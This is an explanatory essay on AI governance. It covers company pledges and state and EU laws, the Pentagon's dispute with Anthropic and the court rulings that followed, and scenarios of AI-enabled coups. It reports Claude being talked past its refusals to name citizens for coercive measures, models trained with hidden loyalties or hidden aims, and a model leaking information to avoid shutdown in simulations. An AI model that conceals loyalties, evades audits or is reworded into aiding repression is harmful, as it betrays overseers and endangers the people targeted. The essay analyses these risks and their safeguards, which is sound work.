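But national laws don't bind foreign rivals. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations of models. This is a reason to seek an agreement with China during the first waits, and perhaps a reason for Congress to hesitate before requiring them.

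### Who checks, what a breach costs and who can repeal

Williams and Freund note that voluntary company policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws and the policies share much of their content, and differ mostly in what happens when a company breaks them.

| Limit | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Who can end it | Status in December 2026 |
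|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The company, with some outside review | Reputation | Its board | In force |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and board committees | No legal penalty | Any signatory, for itself | Signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the company | Reputation | The company | Promised September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | State legislature or Congress | In force since January 2026 |
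| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State legislature or Congress | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU lawmakers | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California's largest fine for one violation would be $1 million, or about 26 minutes' revenue. Publicity from a lawsuit by the state might hurt the company more than the fine.

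California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise safety concerns. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

Anthropic also answers to the state through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz relays the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with Amodei's list of the company's costly choices, including the early delay of Mythos and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The criticism and the list can both be accurate, since a company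 may do more than the law requires and still prefer to keep the extra part voluntary.

Illinois has added an audit requirement, which addresses the main gap in a system based on companies' own reports. The European rules give officials more power, since the AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Companies with the most capable models must, among other things, assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. But in July 2026 European lawmakers loosened the act by postponing its separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

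The White House accord covers more of the leading American companies than any single pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. In the example with two companies, the only consequence it adds for dropping a limit is embarrassment, though auditors could make a breach harder to hide.

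Embedded evaluators would see more than auditors who visit once a year. Anthropic promised in September to give outside experts lasting access to its work, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. For one assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to a German version of their report, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it would help competitors. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should.

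Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let regulators block the release or internal use of dangerous models. Such a law would fix the pledges' most serious weakness, because the company could not dismiss the evaluators or overrule the regulator. But a federal law can also remove protections that states provide. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress earlier in the autumn would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill. Amodei opposed replacing state rules wholesale with a federal law in his November essay.

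Even a strong law of this kind would restrain companies more than governments. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't replace the military limits that OpenAI and Google gave up.

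## The Pentagon dispute over limits on military use

Where AI laws don't cover military use, a supplier can limit what an army does with its model only by contract. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic give up two such limits. Anthropic refused, and by the autumn the department said it had stopped using the company's models. OpenAI meanwhile signed a contract on different terms.

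### An ultimatum over two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value at about that time.

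Anthropic's military customers had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person involved.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI services contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

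Its chief executive defended them on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law on surveillance hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to autonomous weapons because he thinks current models aren't reliable enough, but he says such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and that he has offered to help the department improve the models.

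On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to take Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

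Shortly before the deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

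The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected only work done directly for the department, and he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

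### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract still permits "all lawful purposes", and it reconciles this with the red lines by defining most of the forbidden uses through existing law and policy.

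For example, under the contract the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the policy the contract cites, allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, including rigorous testing. If the department's rules allowed a weapon to fire without human approval, this clause wouldn't forbid it.

The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which left unclear what counted as a constraint. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. The ban includes the use of personal data bought from commercial sources, which was the gap Amodei had described. The department also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate contract.

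| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military and intelligence uses allowed | All lawful purposes allowed |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
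| Where the model runs | On systems used by the department and its contractors | In the cloud only |
| What the company can see | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | Use of the model, through its own classifiers and cleared staff |
| What the company can stop | Nothing technically once the model is in place | Requests its classifiers block |
| If the law changes | The two limits stay the same | OpenAI says the current rules still apply |

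Anthropic had clear rules but almost no means of enforcing them. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company also can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. If an agency had used Claude to compile files on a million Americans, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak.

OpenAI has more technical control because the model runs in the cloud with safeguards that the company can update. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearance also take part in the work. These arrangements could reveal and stop a forbidden use, though outsiders can't check how well they work on classified requests. Surveillance divided into small tasks can also look like ordinary database work. Anthropic found a similar problem with weapons software.

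OpenAI argues that the cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, since these would need the model on the weapon itself. This is convincing for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for a system on a server that picks targets and sends orders to weapons that stay connected.

A change in the law would test the contract most. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later, looser rule wouldn't loosen the contract. The published wording supports this best for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" law, which a court might take to mean the law in force when the department uses the model. It also cites Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, which a president can amend without Congress.

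The March amendment reduces this weakness because it describes the forbidden surveillance directly. But it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the department might argue that it collected Americans' data incidentally while pursuing a foreign target.

OpenAI restated all three limits in July and said it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

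### Who should decide what an army may do

The government's main argument is that military decisions should be democratically accountable. Voters elect the president and Congress, which makes the laws and controls military spending, but they did not elect Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because another supplier might refuse to let its model help defend an ally, and voters couldn't remove the executive who made that choice.

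Another argument against such limits is that they could make a model less reliable in military operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. Even rare refusals can matter if an operation depends heavily on a model. A model that wrongly refused one request in a thousand would have about a 39% chance of refusing at least once in an operation with 500 unrelated requests.

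This risk would have remained even without Anthropic's two exceptions. A model can refuse or fail for many reasons, and allowing every lawful use in a contract doesn't retrain the model. The department also tests each Claude model before using it. In court, the government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

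Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable. Hegseth described the restrictions as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. But a supplier has little veto power over a customer that can replace it. The accusation would be stronger if Claude were the only model that could do the work, or if Anthropic threatened to cut off access during a war.

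The democratic argument also supports limits set by Congress better than a general permission for everything lawful. The department writes its own weapons directive, and the president can change an executive order on intelligence. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive branch can therefore rewrite some of its own limits, just as AI companies can rewrite their pledges. Amodei complained that Congress had yet to catch up with AI-assisted surveillance. If Congress had considered such surveillance and allowed it, Anthropic's refusal would look much more like a company overruling the public.

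### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of the defence code, arose from concerns in 2010 about attacks through the global technology supply chain. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company, which had stated its restrictions openly, didn't meet this definition. The secretary also has to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the government's records didn't explain which alternatives officials had considered. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public announcement, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat.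 By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that the company still had access to the delivered model.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and ideology. Lin further found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. She permanently blocked the designation under section 3252 and the wider boycott but left the department free to choose another supplier.

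### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

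Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as a neutral term that covers Anthropic training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic did so "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). This neutral reading allowed the two rulings to coexist, because section 3252 requires an adversary and the 2018 law, on the majority's reading, doesn't.

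Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable and deferred to the government on national security. The majority accepted the fear that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and relied on two incidents as evidence.

Both incidents look weaker as evidence against Anthropic in Judge Lin's account. In the first, Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader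 Nicolás Maduro in January. But Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law, too, required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

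The majority's reading would cover nearly every AI supplier, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI might be even more exposed than Anthropic, because its classifiers can block a request while an operation is under way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the ruling could also reach a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection. With a definition this broad, a supplier's main safeguard is the requirement that the secretary act reasonably, which the court applied with great deference.

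The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the fact that they applied different statutes doesn't explain this disagreement. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. The timing gives this finding some support, because Hegseth had made the "any lawful use" clause a general rule in early January, before the press covered the dispute widely. The department might therefore have dropped Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet. But it could have done that by letting the contract end. Anthropic's refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth also told every military supplier to stop all business with the company, and Lin's finding of retaliation is a more persuasive explanation for that order.

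### Claude's removal and the appeal

In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department gave itself until 30 September to end its dealings with Anthropic. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

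Michael was less categorical on 20 November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it didn't use it for "war activities", the supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer may leave room for other work. According to news reports in the California court record, the NSA, which is part of the department, began using Mythos in the spring. Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

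He also complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. According to RedState's account of the D.C. case, the company did allow weapons development. Outsiders can't tell which is right because the full terms aren't public. The difference matters because a ban on all weapons work would affect far more of the department's suppliers than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

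Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

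Anthropic's contractors and customers still face some uncertainty. In October, Steptoe noted that the department hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. A contractor might therefore remove Claude from a product as a precaution, even though no contracting officer has told it to.

### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Competition had weakened several earlier AI pledges, but here a company kept its limits under direct pressure from a powerful customer. The lost agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.25% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The boycott was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the designation and the restrictions on its business could cost it billions in 2026 revenue, and more than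 100 business customers had asked about the consequences. Lin's injunction in March contained much of that damage. A smaller company might have given in before it could get an injunction.

The refusal did less to restrain the department, which could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many of his suppliers had never raised such concerns. If five companies could each do the work, and each had an independent 80% chance of keeping a limit under pressure, the chance that all five kept it would be only about 33%, and the department would need just one that didn't. Anthropic's punishment could also make the others less willing to resist. But employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of signing.

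No published evidence shows that the department used Claude or OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Such misuse could remain secret for years, especially if the model's supplier can't see the prompts. The contracts are easy to repair, since a court can overturn the exclusion and a later administration can accept the old terms. But misuse could do lasting harm, because an unreliable weapon could kill people, and copies of a database on millions of citizens could survive after a court ordered the original destroyed.

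A law against using AI to compile profiles of Americans from purchased data would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the model. Because elected officials would write it, it would also answer the government's main objection to limits set by Anthropic. A more modest bill now in the Senate is on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports could reveal failures, but the bill wouldn't settle which military uses to forbid.

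## Seizure of power by people who control AI

The Pentagon dispute concerned what an army may do with AI on its government's behalf. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could also turn AI against the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and to control robots that fully replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they think the most plausible plotters would start out with much smaller aims.

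### What rulers need from other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers also often refuse to join coups. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

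A plotter may not need many soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army does not intervene.

Suppose someone plotting a coup needs 60 soldiers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 60 obey is about 0.2%. Sixty robots running the same model would probably all respond alike, so if the model had a 10% chance of refusing, there would be a 90% chance that all 60 obey. The real difference is smaller because soldiers influence one another, and Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. A model that reliably refused, however, would stop all 60 robots at once.

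AI could replace office staff on an even larger scale. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10^23/10^17) and 10 billion (10^23/10^13) digital workers. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate shows little more than that the workforce could be enormous.

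### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. One is AI that openly puts a single leader's orders first, which they call singular loyalty. In their military example, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey him. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so some of them would carry out an illegal order.

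A leader could use an army's robots to seize power even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Leaders want staff who do as they ask, and a crisis leaves less time for objections. Some leaders have accepted limits on their own power, as George Washington did when he declined to seek a third term, but a country can't rely on its leaders to do so.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Training a prominent model this way would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did that work, a chief executive could order it without involving another person. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to the next one it helped to build, and an army could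 eventually buy a system that had it.

The remaining condition for seizing power is exclusive access to advanced AI. Few organisations can afford to build frontier AI, and governments might merge them into one national project. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous ones. Inside a company, the chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring. If AI has replaced the researchers, few other people would know how capable that version was.

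All three conditions are present in an invented example set in 2030. The US government puts all frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He has these AIs build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the loyalty, and the army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly obey him. When the president moves towards war, the director has robots surround the White House.

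AI could also assist a coup in a country without robot soldiers. A president could use it to find legal loopholes, enforce neglected laws only against opponents and replace the staff of an electoral commission. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who hacked it could use it to tell them all simultaneously that a coup had already succeeded.

### Why such a seizure could last

Dictatorships often end when generals defect, officials stop cooperating or workers strike. A ruler whose army, offices and factories ran on AI that obeyed him would be much safer from all three, and could discard the people who had helped him. In the terms used earlier, the repair rate would fall towards zero because he would no longer need the people who might restore the old system.

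Preventing defections and strikes would not by itself make a dictatorship permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 6% chance of ending each year, with 4 percentage points coming from defections and strikes and 2 from foreign pressure and disputes over succession. Eliminating defections and strikes would raise its expected life from about 17 years to 50. To last indefinitely, it would also have to deal with foreign states and the ruler's death. Davidson and colleagues think that a country with a large enough lead in AI might come to dominate the others, and that AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after the coup.

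A coup would be easier to reverse if it happened before automation was complete. Robots need chips, spare parts and electricity, and the ruler would still depend on people to produce and maintain these.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could lose much of their power even if nobody plots to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence institutions both by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work that institutions depend on. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Past governments have seized property and murdered their own citizens, but they still needed people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet their citizens' basic needs.

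Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, and its repression or neglect cuts citizens' wages by a quarter. If wages are 60% of national income, the government loses 15% of its revenue. If AI has reduced wages to 5% of national income, the government loses little more than 1%, and a general strike would do it little harm.

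Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on citizens tend to become less accountable. The comparison also suggests a limit to the argument, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Institutions that already work well may therefore survive a change in who funds them. Democracies also support many pensioners who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote.

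Kulveit and colleagues would expect voters to lose influence. Companies that resist automation lose business to those that don't. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow automation. Citizens might still live well on public payments or shares in AI companies but lose their say over how the economy develops. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

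This erosion would not involve misuse, since each company and official would be making an ordinary decision. It would be slower than a coup and probably easier to reverse in its early stages, while elections still decide who governs. But citizens might see little reason to object during those stages, because economic growth could be high. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

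### Does better alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator needs well-aligned AI, because he can't carry out his plan with AI that pursues different goals. Aligning AGI with its developers' intentions could keep it from taking power for itself, but could also help its owner take power. Nielsen similarly worried that alignment research makes dangerous AI more useful, but in this case the danger comes more from the AI's owner than from the public.

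They conclude that this trade-off is avoidable and that its size depends on the alignment method. They think many current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but others need not. They recommend work on robustness (keeping a model's limits in place under attack), on methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned, and above all on good governance.

A recent experiment gives some support to the idea that one method can reduce both dangers. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, started from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the principles Claude should follow. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that put such principles into practice, and a similar set based on a handbook about careful work. They trained small add-ons for other models on each set, then subtracted the second set's effects from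 the first's to isolate the constitution's influence.

Although the training material contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, the add-on raised the main test model's resistance rate against jailbreaks spread over several messages by about 30 percentage points. With the add-on, the model also almost stopped leaking embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown in simulated office work. But its refusal rate for harmless test requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and it became worse at programming and using tools.

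The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the attackers in these tests were outsiders trying to trick a model through conversation. A chief executive has other options, because whoever runs the model can turn the add-on's strength up or down. This helps a provider respond to a suspicious customer, but it also lets the provider switch the protection off. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a simple trade-off between alignment and resistance to misuse by customers, but it provides little evidence about misuse by owners.

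### Surveillance with fewer analysts

Governments already use AI to replace some of the people who watch their citizens. According to Anthropic's September report, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once had many teams of analysts but now has one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians included a heading for scandals and other leverage.

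Lakana 360, the Malian platform that survived Anthropic's ban, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice when they change cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The component that writes a file on any phone number once required a warrant, but that requirement was removed at the operator's request, so an intelligence officer can now get the file without a warrant. A telephone company employee who received the same demand could have insisted on seeing the court order.

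In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude to build tools for a shared surveillance system. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 Twitter posts, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software.

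A refusal also failed in a Chinese police case. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. If a human analyst had refused, the supervisor would have had to persuade the analyst or find another one.

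In these cases, AI replaced clerks, programmers and analysts, which is a real but small part of what the coup scenario requires. In some of them, Claude also helped identify people to watch. But people still gave the orders, and none of the cases involved robots replacing police or soldiers. All three governments had security services long before they used Claude. An ordinary office could also have done some of the work. For example, one person spending ten seconds on each of the 155,216 posts could read them all in about 11 working weeks. The cases, which come only from Anthropic, best fit the slower route in Davidson and colleagues' account, where a government that already holds power becomes able to watch and punish more people.

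### Doubts about speed, concentration and obedience

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at nearly everything vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Davidson and colleagues cite, the median date ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the milestone was defined. Progress since then has been fast, but armies would still have to adopt the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, and this applies strongly to armed forces, which have to test weapons and train people to use them. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition could force governments to hurry, and that a few automated battalions might be enough to seize power.

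The concentration of AI is even less certain. In 2025, the cost of building a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to match a given level of performance was falling about threefold. At those rates, if a frontier model costs $1 billion this year, next year's would cost $2.5 billion, but a competitor could then match this year's model for about $330 million. This makes it harder to reach the frontier but easier to match earlier models. More than 20 organisations have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Open-weight models now trail the best ones by a matter of months, according to Epoch AI's measurements.

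A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did. A project with a four-month lead would then be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, an erratic text generator from 2019. The danger of exclusive access therefore depends heavily on whether such a jump happens.

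A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a well-informed plotter, but it wouldn't deter an overconfident one, whose coup could do lasting damage whether or not he ended up in charge.

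### AI that follows the law or refuses a power grab

One proposed remedy is to train AI to obey the law even when the person it works for orders otherwise. In the case of Lakana 360, a model that recognised and respected the Malian law on court orders would have refused to write software that avoided them.

A coup is a harder test for robot soldiers that are meant to obey the law, because plotters usually claim to be acting legally. During a constitutional crisis, the courts, the parliament and the president may each claim that the law is on their side. Robot soldiers would have less information about the situation than people at the scene, and a commander could give them false news or a forged court order. He could also use his own AI to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept but a human officer would find absurd. A president who already controlled the legislature could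 change the law to make his orders legal.

Some dangerous acts, such as a company building a hidden loyalty into its own model, may not be illegal. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to explicitly forbid help with coups and hidden loyalties in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. They would also limit what any one person can order. Military commands would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one senior officer, and a judge might be able to veto them.

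Someone plotting to seize power could get around a model's trained refusals as customers already do, because much of what they need, such as lobbying plans or a list of software flaws, looks like ordinary work. Companies can review their logs for suspicious patterns afterwards, but that is too late if a single wrong response by a military system decides the outcome. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which lack most refusals, so anyone who gets access to one doesn't need to trick the public version. Companies could require several people to approve access to these versions, or train them only for particular tests.

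### Audits and separate suppliers

A model's refusals offer no protection if they are faked, so auditors would have to look for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Teams that could examine the model's training data succeeded, while a team that could only converse with the model failed. Access therefore matters a great deal, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can now get it inside a company, although Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

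Auditors might also need their own AI. Tools from the company under audit could share the hidden loyalty, and tools from a weaker competitor might miss it. A company can make tampering harder by dividing development among teams and having several people review all the code. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which can reveal later changes to the model but not earlier tampering.

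Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit the damage from one compromised model. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of delivering a system with a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three equal suppliers, there is about a 14% chance that at least a third of the force is compromised, but less than a 1% chance that most of it is. Using several suppliers helps only if the remaining robots and soldiers would intervene, because small forces have carried out successful coups while others stood by. The approach also fails if all three suppliers designed their systems with the same company's AI.

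### Sharing access and information

If only one person can use the most capable AI, nobody else may be able to see what he is doing or stop him. Giving it to everyone would help terrorists and criminals. Davidson and colleagues would draw the line differently for each kind of capability:

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Several government bodies oversee it, with no wide release |
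| Finding and exploiting software flaws | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Strategy and legal analysis | The public where possible, otherwise all major parties, auditors and staff |

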